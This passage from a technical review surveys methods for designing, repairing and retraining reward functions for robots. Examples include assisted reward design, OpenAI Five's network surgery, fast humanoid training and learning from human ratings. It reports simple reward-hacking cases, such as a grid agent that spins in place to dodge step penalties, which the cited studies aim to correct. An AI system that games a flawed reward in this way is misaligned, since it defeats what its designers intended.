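Somebody therefore has to think of the right map. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had software suggest it. The software looks for the map on which the designer's next reward should remove the most uncertainty:

$$\text{gain}(M) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \text{reward written for } M)\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the true weights. In Alice's case, another map of dirt and grass would leave the three lava weights equally likely, while the map with the lava shortcut would leave little doubt about which one is correct.

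He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to change lanes among two other cars and two traffic cones, with about 274,000 possible starting positions. In one experiment, a program simulated the designer, choosing rewards by much the same formula that the method uses to interpret them. The suggested scenes reduced regret faster than random scenes or the most crowded ones. Some of the useful scenes looked easy, including one in which the car crashed on a nearly empty road.

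They also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who revised their rewards over four rounds. The researchers counted how often the resulting cars broke any of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. The cars broke the rules least often when the software had chosen the scenes. The evidence goes beyond simulated designers, but it doesn't include lay people.

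For each suggestion, the software planned a drive for each of 500 possible rewards in each of 64 scenes, or 32,000 drives. This took four minutes because the simulation was simple enough for the software to plan 500 drives at once. Planning them one at a time would have taken about three and a half hours. If each drive had required training a new neural network, a single suggestion would have taken more than two months, even at three minutes per network, the shortest training time in the Hungry-Thirsty study. He and Dragan call this direct use of reinforcement learning intractable.

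The search is also limited to scenes the simulator can produce, and a designer who has never thought of lava is unlikely to have included it. He and Dragan warn that failures remain possible if the robot's later surroundings differ drastically from those available during development.

### Designers who are wrong in training too

Inverse reward design can make up for what a designer left out, but it treats the designer's mistakes on the training maps as intentional. A program that applied it to P25's reward from the Hungry-Thirsty study would infer that P25 probably wanted an agent that never eats.

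Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that the method needs a written reward that already leads to nearly optimal behaviour. They developed a repair method for rewards that don't. A person compares runs of the trained policy with runs of some reference policy, which doesn't have to be good. From these comparisons, a program learns a correction g to the written reward:

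$$r_{\text{repaired}}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

When the written reward ranks two runs wrongly, the program tends to lower the worse run's score rather than raise the better one's. This suits the cup robot, whose reward gave too high a score to something undesirable.

In simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, the method matched or outperformed every alternative tested, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. However, the preferences came from a program that knew the true reward, because asking experts would have cost too much. Each round also requires training a new policy, so the method avoids revising the reward by hand but not retraining.

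A designer can also be wrong about the world. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. If the supervisor confuses the switches, every reward that looks right to them sends the robot to the unsafe state. Inverse reward design can't solve this, because there is no single "true reward" to infer that would both satisfy the supervisor and work in reality. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead infer which states the supervisor might expect the robot to reach or avoid, and ask about the ones that cause a conflict.

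In Mechergui and Sreedharan's grid worlds, their program asked between 1 and 14 questions on average, depending on the map. A simplified version of inverse reward design asked no questions and violated between one and six of the person's expectations on average. The comparison is weak evidence about the original method, because the simplified version skipped the inference over possible rewards. Mechergui and Sreedharan's program was also given a full description of the person's mistaken beliefs, which a real robot would have to learn.

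### Avoiding, asking or guessing

A cautious robot may not move at all. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 20 and the only route crosses two squares of dirt and two of an unknown terrain. In the worst case, the crossing subtracts 42, so the trip is worth 20 − 42 = −22. Staying put is worth 0, so the robot doesn't move. This is sensible if the unknown terrain is lava, but the robot would also stay put if it were gravel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot also avoids good things, "like a giant pot of gold".

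How the robot behaves when in doubt also depends on the reference point that worst-case planning needs for comparing rewards. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tends to stay there. If it is the average behaviour in training, the robot looks for a route similar to those it already knows. Using the training average worked best in Lavaland, where such a route usually existed.

Later methods are also cautious but represent uncertainty about the reward differently. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues represent it with a group of neural networks, so nobody has to specify in advance what is dangerous. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes training a policy against a set of plausible rewards instead of a single one.

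The robot could also ask the user about the reward. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of a flight-booking program whose user forgot to penalise overnight flights. With their method, the program asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would lead it to book an overnight flight for $6 and one that would lead to a daytime flight for $8. Her choice shows how much she minds flying at night. In tests with simulated users, as few as five small questions of this kind led to better results than ordinary inverse reward design. But Mindermann and colleagues concede that the method can't find the weight of a feature, such as lava, that never occurs in training.

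In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replace the written reward with demonstrations. If someone shows a robot arm how to carry coffee, always keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances, the demonstrations leave it unclear whether the laptop matters. Their program looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". The person then gives more demonstrations to address that uncertainty. In a study with a real robot arm, these demonstrations were more informative than ones people gave without guidance.

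The program still needs a list of features that might matter, which a language model can propose. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses comparisons instead of demonstrations, also assumes that such a list is available. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) says it is often unrealistic to expect to have the right features before a robot goes into use.

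*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the purpose behind a person's demonstrations, such as "pack art supplies", and match each new object to a familiar one that serves the same purpose. A robot that learned to pack a paintbrush then also packs modelling clay, but not a toothbrush. In simulations with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, the method predicted a person's preference between two behaviours more accurately than methods that matched objects by appearance or name. It improved on the next best method by 7% on the simpler tasks and 20% on the harder ones, without retraining or a new reward.

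The language model still guesses when it is unsure. It can only give a new object the value of a familiar one or mark it as irrelevant. With Alice's weights, the largest penalty it could give lava is the one for grass, −3 per square. The shortcut through the lava would then score −8, the same as the safe detour.

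## What retraining costs: OpenAI Five and later systems

Peng and colleagues call retraining expensive but give no figure. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for one large project, OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. The game and the system's design changed about every two weeks during training. Each time, OpenAI's team could adapt the old policy or start again from random values, and the paper reports the resources needed for both.

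### Ten months of training

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five chose about 20,000 actions for each of its heroes, compared with about 80 moves in a typical game of chess. Copies of one neural network with about 159 million adjustable values controlled its five heroes, and the system learned by playing against itself and its older versions.

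OpenAI's developers wrote the reward function once, at the start, using their knowledge of the game, and made only minor tweaks when the game changed. It was a shaped reward, with points for things like collecting resources as well as for winning. The developers did keep adjusting a setting called team spirit, which controls how much each hero is rewarded for its team's results instead of its own. Most of the disruption came from new versions of the game, which Valve, its publisher, released with new items and rules, and from the developers giving the system new actions, new information and a larger network.

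The project ran from June 2018 to April 2019 and included about 180 days of training. Berner and colleagues measure the computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days by the match against the champions. That figure covers only the processors that adjusted the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost in dollars. Choosing actions in the practice games accounted for another 30%, running the games for 30%, and overheads for 10%.

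### Surgery on a trained network

The safe response to such changes is to train from scratch, because the old network may no longer fit. Adding three timers to the observations, for example, requires three more network inputs, and random weights on those inputs would disturb what the network has already learned. The team instead edited the old network so that it fitted the new set-up but played as before, a method it called surgery.

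Consider a layer that multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W. The team gave any new inputs a weight of zero:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix} = Wx + 0 \cdot x_{\text{new}} = Wx$$

The layer's output stays the same, and so does the system's play. If the new information is useful, further training moves the zeros to better values.

To widen a layer, the team gave the new units random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the units had no effect on the next layer at first. The incoming weights had to be random because identical units would receive the same updates and stay identical.

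Some changes preserved the system's behavior only approximately. The units in the network's memory feed back into one another, and when the team doubled that memory, it used random weights just small enough not to reduce the system's skill noticeably. The team had no easy way to remove inputs, so it left obsolete ones in place and fixed them at constant values.

If the rules of the game change, editing the network isn't enough, because its old strategy may now be wrong. New game versions usually caused little trouble, but adding new actions could. For example, a script had controlled "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. When the team gave the network full control of buyback all at once, the network misused it and began adapting its whole strategy to games in which every hero misused it. The team prevented this by introducing the new action in a slowly growing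 share of games.

The team carried out more than twenty successful surgeries over the ten months, and many other attempts failed. It switched to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against the champions, which would have been impossible if it had retrained the policy from scratch.

### Starting again

After the match, the team trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch, using the final network design and the final version of the game throughout. Rerun trained from 18 May to 12 July 2019 on 1,024 GPUs and 51,200 CPUs. It used about 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used. Multiplying its batch size by its number of updates gives more than 1.7 trillion time steps of play. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training.

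Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty restarts of two months each would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40. By the same arithmetic, the restarts would have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, nearly four times the actual total. The estimate assumes that the team would have trained every version to full strength, but the team admits that it would probably have made fewer changes. Rerun also took less compute than the first run partly because the first run had already shown which settings worked.

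The last change of game version allows a more direct comparison of adapting and restarting. The adapted system beat the world champions eight days after the switch. The restart took eight weeks but produced a much stronger player. Adapting was therefore better for a team with a deadline, unless it needed the strongest possible policy, in which case restarting was better. There was only one run of each kind, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to chance.

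The restart also had a problem with Divine Rapier, a powerful Dota 2 item that the enemy can pick up when its owner dies. When the system trained from scratch with Divine Rapier available, it began using the item and got worse. The original system, which avoided this problem, had encountered the item only late in training, when the heroes already shared the team's reward fully. Berner and colleagues suspect that this timing made the difference. A restart can therefore fail on a task that an older policy learned without trouble, even with the same reward.

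### Simulated humanoids in minutes

OpenAI Five needed thousands of processors because a game of Dota 2 is long and slow to simulate. Walking is a much shorter task, and one graphics processor can now simulate thousands of robots at once.

On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, leading algorithms still failed many tasks after 48 hours of training. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) solved a range of these tasks in under three hours on one processor. Later that year, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used FastTD3 and a related algorithm, FastSAC, to train humanoids to walk on rough ground while the simulator pushed them, then moved the policies to real robots. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a humanoid for the same kind of task in under a minute with the XSoma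 method.

| Method | Task | Graphics processors | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastTD3, May 2025 | Range of HumanoidBench tasks | One A100 | Under 3 hours |
| FastSAC and FastTD3, December 2025 | Walking on rough ground | One RTX 4090 | 15 minutes |
| FastSAC, as timed in November 2026 | Walking on rough ground | One H100 | About 9.5 minutes |
| XSoma, November 2026 | Walking on rough ground | One H100 | 2.5 minutes |
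| XSoma, November 2026 | Walking on rough ground | Four H100s | 0.77 minutes |

Only the last three rows use the same type of processor and the same definition of success. They show that XSoma is about four times as fast as FastSAC on one processor. Using four processors shortens training further but raises total processor time from 2.5 minutes to about 3.1.

XSoma is faster mainly because it needs only an eighth as many environment steps. It learns a model of how the robot moves and then trains the policy on movements the model predicts. Both the model and the reward are formulas, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change to the policy would change the return. FastSAC has to learn this from the results of its actions.

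XSoma's training times exclude starting and compiling the software, which takes between 20 seconds and about three minutes. On four processors, this startup can take longer than the training. Bohlinger and Peters have tested the policy only in simulation.

Training still takes hours on some tasks. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports that training FastTD3 on nine tasks took 20.2 hours in total on one RTX 4090, an average of more than two hours per task.

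### Faster algorithms, new rewards

A designer who switches to a faster algorithm may have to revise the reward. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid with FastTD3 on a reward that others had tuned for PPO, an older algorithm. PPO had produced a natural walk with this reward, but the FastTD3 policy jerked the humanoid's arms too abruptly for use on a real robot. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth walk, and the revision was quick because each attempt took little time to train. With the same penalties, PPO learned slowly and produced a walk that was too slow. Booth and colleagues also found, in the Hungry-Thirsty task, that a reward that suits one algorithm may not suit another.

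Short training times also help designers simplify rewards. Rewards for humanoid walking often have more than 20 terms. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten, which left fewer weights to balance and made it easier to try many settings. Their reward still covers foot height, upright posture and smooth movement, among other things, so choosing the terms still required knowing what matters on a real robot. They also found that a discount factor of 0.97 worked well for walking, while copying human motions such as dancing needed 0.99.

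Retraining also continues after the simulated robot walks. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a policy in simulation, try it on the robot and find an error in the simulator. They correct the error, retrain and try again until the policy is reliable. Fast training shortens one step of this cycle, but the engineers still have to watch the robot and work out why it stumbled.

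### One robot at a time

A physical robot still has to practise in real time, but this need not take long. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-kilogram four-legged robot to walk in eight minutes of practice.

The reward was harder to compute on the real robot than in simulation because it depended mainly on the robot's speed, which a simulator provides exactly. The real robot had to estimate its speed from its joints and motion sensors. Estimates based on acceleration alone drifted within seconds, and combining them with leg movements gave values that were consistently too low. A motion-capture system would help, but only in a laboratory.

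Two-legged robots also fall more. Bohlinger and Peters (2026) address both problems in *STRIDE*, where the reward uses only the robot's own motion sensor. They trained one simulated humanoid at a time, to imitate the conditions of learning on real hardware. In all four runs, two on each of two robot models, the humanoid learned to walk after 12 to 14 minutes of experience, which is only about 36,000 to 42,000 environment steps at 50 actions per second.

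The simulated humanoids fell about 440 times in 13 minutes of practice, or roughly once every two seconds. If a person needed a minute to set a real robot upright after each fall, the same practice would take more than seven hours of work, not counting repairs. Without STRIDE's two main improvements, stiffer joints and the use of left-right symmetry, the humanoids fell over 2,000 times on average.

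A machine can do some of this work. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm holds a small humanoid robot during training, detects failures and resets it. People still have to design and tune the sequence of exercises for each task.

Robot arms also need someone to supervise their training, even though they don't fall over. According to *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), current methods need at least an hour of training on the real robot to reach a workable solution. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025), an operator marks each attempt as a success or failure and then resets the scene.

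These marks can replace a written reward. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) improved a large pre-trained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. For two of their three real-world tasks, the reward was 1 when the operator pressed a button to confirm success and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward was enough because the robot began with a trained policy, and a person took over when it went wrong.

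The researchers collected about 20 episodes with human corrections for each task and then let the robot practise for 70 more. They compared BEE with an earlier method, RLT, on the same amount of data:

| Task | Success before | Success with BEE | Human control during BEE training | Success with RLT | Human control during RLT training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 100% | 12% | 58% | 23% |
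| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 85% | 17% | 22% | 62% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 37% | 90% | 65% | 73% | 85% |

Human control means the share of time steps in which the operator moved the robot. For the snack packet, 90 attempts of 30 to 60 seconds each come to 45 to 90 minutes of robot time, plus the time to reset the scene. An owner could do this without knowing what a discount factor is, but would have to stay with the robot throughout. For the cloth, the researchers needed a more technical reward, which used a vision program to measure how well the cloth matched the frame.

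### When the old policy gets in the way

RLT's result for the charger shows that a warm start can make a policy worse if training stops too early. The robot succeeded 90% of the time before the extra training and 58% afterwards. With about three times as much practice, RLT reached 97%.

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argued that researchers should routinely build on existing policies instead of starting every experiment from random values. This works best when most of what the policy has learned still applies, as it did after most changes to Dota 2. It can go wrong when the old policy keeps the system from learning what has changed.

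In *Towards Adapting Reinforcement Learning Agents to New Tasks*, Ramaswamy and Senanayake (2024) trained an agent on a grid of nine squares to reach a green square worth 20 points and avoid a red one worth −20. They then swapped the two rewards and retrained the agent, starting from its old estimates. When the agent always took the action it currently rated best, it never learned the new task in 20,000 episodes. When it acted at random, it succeeded reliably after 9,390 episodes, and when it alternated between its own choices and an expert's, it did so after 1,590.

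The old estimates probably explain the failure. The agent still expected to lose 20 points at the red square, but only about 10 by wandering around the empty squares until time ran out. It therefore favored wandering over visiting the red square, where it would have discovered that the square was now worth 20. The new reward was correct, but the agent needed random moves or an expert's help to benefit from it.

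Further training can also damage skills that are still useful, which researchers call forgetting. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned a natural walk from demonstrations, then lost some of it during later reinforcement learning. The remedy was to keep training the robot to imitate the demonstrations during the reinforcement learning, while the program adjusted the balance between the two.

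In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) made the torso of a simulated two-legged walker three or five times as heavy but kept the reward the same, a pure state shift. Retraining the controller directly, like several other obvious remedies, either failed to improve the walking or made it worse at the original weight. Leaving the old controller unchanged and training a small add-on for each new condition worked better. Each add-on corrects the controller's actions only when the program recognises that condition. BEE also leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small network to correct its actions.

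A network can also become less able to learn anything new, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. A later paper, also titled *FastDSAC* (2026), warns that this can happen when fast simulators encourage designers to make more updates from each sample. Berner and colleagues did not establish why OpenAI Five levelled off below Rerun, but lost plasticity and leftovers from surgery are both possible reasons. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member set 128 obsolete values in the network to zero. The edited system won about 55% of its games against the unedited one, an improvement that months of training had not produced.

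After some state shifts, a policy can adapt without a reward. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) control a simulated robot with a group of networks, each receiving data from a different random selection of sensors. If one sensor fails, the networks that don't use it still produce sensible actions. The program combines the actions from all the networks, giving more weight to the more confident ones, and trains every network to match the result while the robot keeps moving. The robots recovered most of their performance, but groups in which every network received data from all the sensors did not recover. The method needs some networks to still produce suitable actions, so it can't help an owner who wants the robot to do something different.

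### A new controller for each plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma with magnetic fields, usually for research on fusion energy. Its control system has to adjust the currents in the magnetic coils continually, because instabilities can grow within milliseconds. Reinforcement learning can train a policy to do this, but a policy trained for one plasma shape and current may not work for another. Plasma physicists therefore need new policies regularly, even when nothing has failed.

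*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes a controller that needs retraining for each new target, such as a plasma current of 700,000 amperes. Training takes 25,000 steps and 22 minutes on one RTX 4090. The controller trains entirely in a model of the tokamak that the researchers built from data, so retraining uses no time on the real machine.

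In Peng and colleagues' terms, a new target is a reward shift, but a mild one. The physicists know which shape and current they want. Once a specialist has written a reward that measures the distance from the target, the physicists can presumably change the target without changing the formula. Much of the difficulty lies in building a good enough model of the machine, which the 22 minutes don't include.

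Other tokamak teams train controllers in simulation. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), by Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, reports changes that cut the training time for new tasks by a factor of three or more. The researchers then tested the new controllers on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes training a policy in a detailed simulator and connecting it to the DIII-D tokamak's existing control system.

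### Computing, robot time and human attention

The retraining project in the earlier example needed 60 training runs. At 15 minutes each, 60 runs of humanoid walking take 15 hours on one RTX 4090. At XSoma's speed on one H100, they take two and a half hours, plus start-up time. For a task like this, computing no longer makes retraining expensive, and a program that searches for rewards automatically can do many more runs than a person would try.

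On a physical robot, the same plan still takes a lot of operator time. If each run needed 90 attempts, as in the BEE experiments, 60 runs would need 5,400 attempts. At one minute per attempt, including the reset, an operator would spend 90 hours beside the robot. Starting from a trained policy and using a simple success button can save most of that time, because the owner may need only one run.

Someone also has to check the result, and a good score early in training can be misleading. In early versions of XSoma, the simulated humanoid walked well at first, but after about 45 minutes of training it sank into a crouch and then fell in up to 61% of test episodes. The cause was the random variation that the program added to every robot's actions during training, not the reward. Because every robot had this variation, the program had no data on how the policy behaved without it. Bohlinger and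 Peters fixed the problem by removing the variation for half of the robots. They discovered the problem only because they kept training and testing for much longer than the few minutes the robot needed to learn to walk.

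## Repairing a household robot without writing a reward

Faster training doesn't help an owner who can't write a reward. In Peng and colleagues' method, when the household robot fails with the glass mug, the owner gives a demonstration and answers a question about the scene, both of which are easier than writing a reward. If the owner says that all mugs should be handled alike, the robot can reuse movements it already knows.

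### From one demonstration to many

The method works as follows:

1. The robot tries the task, and the owner says that it failed.
2. The owner demonstrates the right movements once, in the same scene.
3. A program edits the scene, for example by changing the mug's colour or material, and runs the old policy in each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit after which the policy makes nearly the same movements as the owner.
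4. The program shows the owner the failed run and the successful run in the edited scene, and asks whether the feature it changed should matter.
5. If the owner says no, the program copies the demonstration many times. Each copy shows a mug of a different material but keeps the movements the same.
6. The program trains the policy to imitate the demonstration and its copies. If the robot fails again, the process starts over.

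The successful run in step 4 is called a counterfactual, because it shows what the robot would have done if something in the scene had been different. To find it, the program solves this problem:

$$\min_{\Delta\phi} \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(s'_0)_i^j \neq \Phi(s_0^{\text{cf}})_i^j\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad |a_t^{\text{cf}} - a_t^{h}| < \epsilon \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Φ turns a picture of a scene into a list of features, such as the colour (feature j) of the mug (object i). The scene where the robot failed is s′₀, the edited scene is s₀ᶜᶠ, and Δφ is the edit. 𝟙 is 1 for each feature that differs between the two scenes and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the changed features. The condition on the right requires the old policy's action in the edited scene, aᶜᶠ, to be within a small distance ε of the owner's action, aʰ, at every step.

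Suppose the robot failed with a blue glass mug while a cat was in the room. It would still fail if the cat were gone or if the mug were red, but it would succeed if the mug were ceramic. A red ceramic mug in a room without a cat would also work, but that takes three changes instead of one, so the program asks only about the material.

One answer from the owner can replace many demonstrations. If the mug's material and colour don't matter, a single demonstration yields 24 training examples across four materials and six colours. The copies repeat the owner's movements exactly, so they are useful only if the robot can grip every version of the mug in the same way.

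If the owner says the feature does matter, the program makes no copies, and the policy has only the one demonstration to learn from. The method therefore saves much more work after a state shift than after a reward shift.

### Twenty people and three simulations

Peng and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. In the first, an agent moves to a coloured goal. In the second, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and then goes to the goal. In the third, called VIMA, a robot arm places one object on another. The objects come in 29 shapes and 81 colours.

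A pilot study in VIMA tested whether people need the counterfactuals. Five people chose, without help, which features mattered to a task, and none did better than chance. Two chose too many features because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three chose too few because they didn't imagine other scenes. For example, when told to put an object on the blue pan, they selected the target's colour but not its shape, because the target in front of them was a pan. Lay people also made both kinds of mistake when they wrote goals and scores for robots.

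The main study had 20 participants, about a quarter of whom reported a technical background. Each judged 12 failures, for a total of 240 responses. People identified the cause of a failure significantly more often when they saw a counterfactual than when they saw only the failed run (p < 0.001 in all three simulations), and the gain was largest in VIMA. The paper calls the study between-subject, which would mean that different people saw the two versions, but it describes a procedure in which participants saw each task first without the counterfactual and then with it. Some of the gain may therefore have come from a second look at the problem.

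Policies also learned more efficiently when trained at the higher accuracy people reached with counterfactuals than at the accuracy they reached without them. The researchers simulated these accuracy levels rather than training a robot on each person's answers. They varied the correct feature as often as participants had identified it, and a random feature the rest of the time. The test covered only features that did not matter to the task.

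When a feature mattered to the task, participants recognized this in 79% of responses. For example, they rejected a counterfactual with a red object when the task was to go to the blue one. In the other 21%, the method would have trained the robot to ignore a difference that mattered. The researchers assigned the goals, so the figure measures how well people apply a stated goal, not how well they express their own.

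A real owner would face further difficulties. In the experiments, a program that had been given the task supplied the demonstrations. The researchers also provided the list of features and the tool for editing scenes, both of which would be hard to obtain for a cluttered kitchen. The search tried every edit and used inside information about the order of the objects. In VIMA, a single object has 29 × 81 = 2,349 combinations of shape and colour, and two objects have about 5.5 million. Peng and colleagues concede that such a search may not be practical.

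They also did not retrain a robot with reinforcement learning for comparison. Even the original policies had learned by imitation, from ten demonstrations per task. The results show that a well-chosen question makes imitation more efficient, but not that it takes fewer resources than writing a reward and retraining.

### Naming the feature

Merker and colleagues, whose robot names the feature it is unsure about, cite this method as the closest to their own. Their 12 participants guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug, giving three demonstrations of about 16 seconds for each task. Before demonstrating, they either received no guidance, watched the robot's current behaviour, or read a sentence that named the uncertain feature. Those who only watched the robot often misidentified the feature, much like the people in Peng and colleagues' pilot.

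When people had read the sentence, the reward learned from their demonstrations improved by about 2% of the range between the worst and best behaviour. In the other two conditions, it got slightly worse. Much of the difference came from the learning program, which gave the named feature extra weight. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

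The sentence didn't make the work feel easier, and only five of the 12 people preferred it. Five others preferred to watch the robot first, one of them because correcting an existing path was easier than starting afresh. The participants had moderate experience with robots, and the sentence always named the right feature, whereas a real system would sometimes name the wrong one.

### Ratings and comparisons

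People can also judge what a robot does without demonstrating anything. In the most common method, they watch two short clips and choose the better one. A program trains a neural network to predict a reward for every step, assuming that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards in each clip. If the network gives clip A 3 points and clip B 1 point, it predicts that the person will choose A with a probability of 0.88. If the person chooses B, training narrows the gap. The finished network then serves as the reward function for ordinary reinforcement learning, so nobody has to write a formula, but the robot still has to be retrained.

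*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with having people rate a single clip as good or bad. Twenty non-experts spent 30 minutes on each method. They gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, for a total of roughly 420 ratings or 260 comparisons, and found rating less demanding. Training continued after they had finished, up to 4 million environment steps.

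On two tasks with a known reward, running and swimming, ratings worked at least as well as comparisons. Six participants also taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip, which its standard reward doesn't describe. The best policies from both methods succeeded. This is good evidence that people who can't write a reward can still convey what they want.

Expertise still seemed to help. One of the researchers also gave both kinds of feedback, and the resulting policies beat the non-experts' average. But this comparison included only one researcher and one run per task. The researcher also knew both the simulations and the method, so it's unclear which kind of knowledge mattered. Results varied widely among the non-experts. In the running task, one person's ratings led to a final score below −10, while most other runs ended above 20. White and colleagues suspect that some participants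 hadn't understood the task.

Better algorithms can learn more from the same ratings. White and colleagues' method pushes all clips with the same rating towards the same return, even if some are better than others. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, require only that clips with a higher rating have a higher return. Their method did better on human ratings, although participants again differed substantially.

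Better comparison tools may also help. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten practitioners spent 21 minutes comparing whole groups of behaviours and 21 minutes comparing pairs. The group tool led to better policies in seven of ten sessions. However, the study included no lay users, and if the tools were equally good, a result at least this favourable would still occur by chance about one time in six.

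A sensible answer can also mislead the algorithm. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose one clip shows the car making three moves away from the goal and picking up a coin, for −2 points, and another shows it making three moves towards the goal, for −3. The formula above predicts that people will usually choose the first clip. But someone who looks at where the car is heading will choose the second, and the network will learn the wrong rewards.

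Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge clips in the way an algorithm assumes, and rewording the question also helped in some cases. But when people had to apply their training to a new task, their answers no longer fitted one of the assumed patterns, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring. An owner who gives feedback may therefore also need some training, though less than someone who writes a reward.

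### Teaching a missing feature

Peng and colleagues' program can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list, such as closeness to a laptop. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) let a person add the missing feature. The person places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems safe. Their program assumes that the feature keeps getting weaker along this path, which they call a feature trace.

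A trace contains a lot of information for one movement of the arm. In the experiments with a real robot, a trace had 39 recorded states on average. The order of every pair of states is known, so a trace of that length gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons, and ten give more than 7,000 comparisons.

Twelve people then taught a simulated arm three features, its distances from a table, a laptop and a person, using ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the researchers' than to an untrained network's. The gap between participants and researchers was not significant (p = 0.096), but with only 12 people this doesn't show that the two groups taught equally well.

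The researchers also used the participants' features to learn complete rewards, which were more accurate than rewards learned from experts' demonstrations of the whole task. However, participants taught only the features, and experts supplied the corrections that determined how much weight each feature got. All 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues warn that an owner may not know how to demonstrate something abstract, such as comfort.

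### Marking what went wrong

An owner whose robot already has a reward might prefer to correct it. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, developed a method for this called ITERS. Training pauses at intervals, and the program shows the user the ten runs that score highest on the current reward. The user marks any unwanted behaviour and explains what is wrong with it, for example by pointing to a feature or an action. The program makes 10,000 variations of each marked section that keep the part the user objected to, and trains a network to recognise the behaviour. The corrected reward is, in effect,

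$$r_t = R_{\text{written}}(s_t, a_t) - \lambda M_t$$

where M_t is the network's estimate of how often the user has marked behaviour like that of the last few steps, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Marking the same behaviour again increases the penalty.

In one test, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step forward, but loses nothing for turning. If the goal is four squares away, walking there scores 1 − 4 = −3 without discounting, while turning on the spot forever scores 0. The agent therefore learns to turn on the spot, a fault much like the cup robot's. ITERS corrected this with an average of three marked sections. In a stock-management task, where the agent placed orders too often, it needed about four. In a motorway simulation, where the agent changed lanes too often, it needed about 123, because the behaviour can take many more forms.

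These numbers understate the work. The grid agent trained for 50 rounds, with ten runs to review after each, so a user might have to look through 500 runs to find the three sections to mark. The explanations can also be technical. The one for the stock-management task was a database-style rule that counts the orders in a week.

Somebody must also choose λ. A value of 0.1 worked best on the grid. After 50 rounds with 0.05, the agent still did not perform as well as one trained on the correct reward, and 0.2 was slower than 0.1. The motorway task needed a value of 2. The researchers tried these values by hand and compared the results with the correct reward, which an owner would not have. All the feedback also came from a program, so although ITERS shows that a few marks can contain enough information to repair a reward, it does not show that lay people can supply them.

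### Lay teachers in 2025 and 2026

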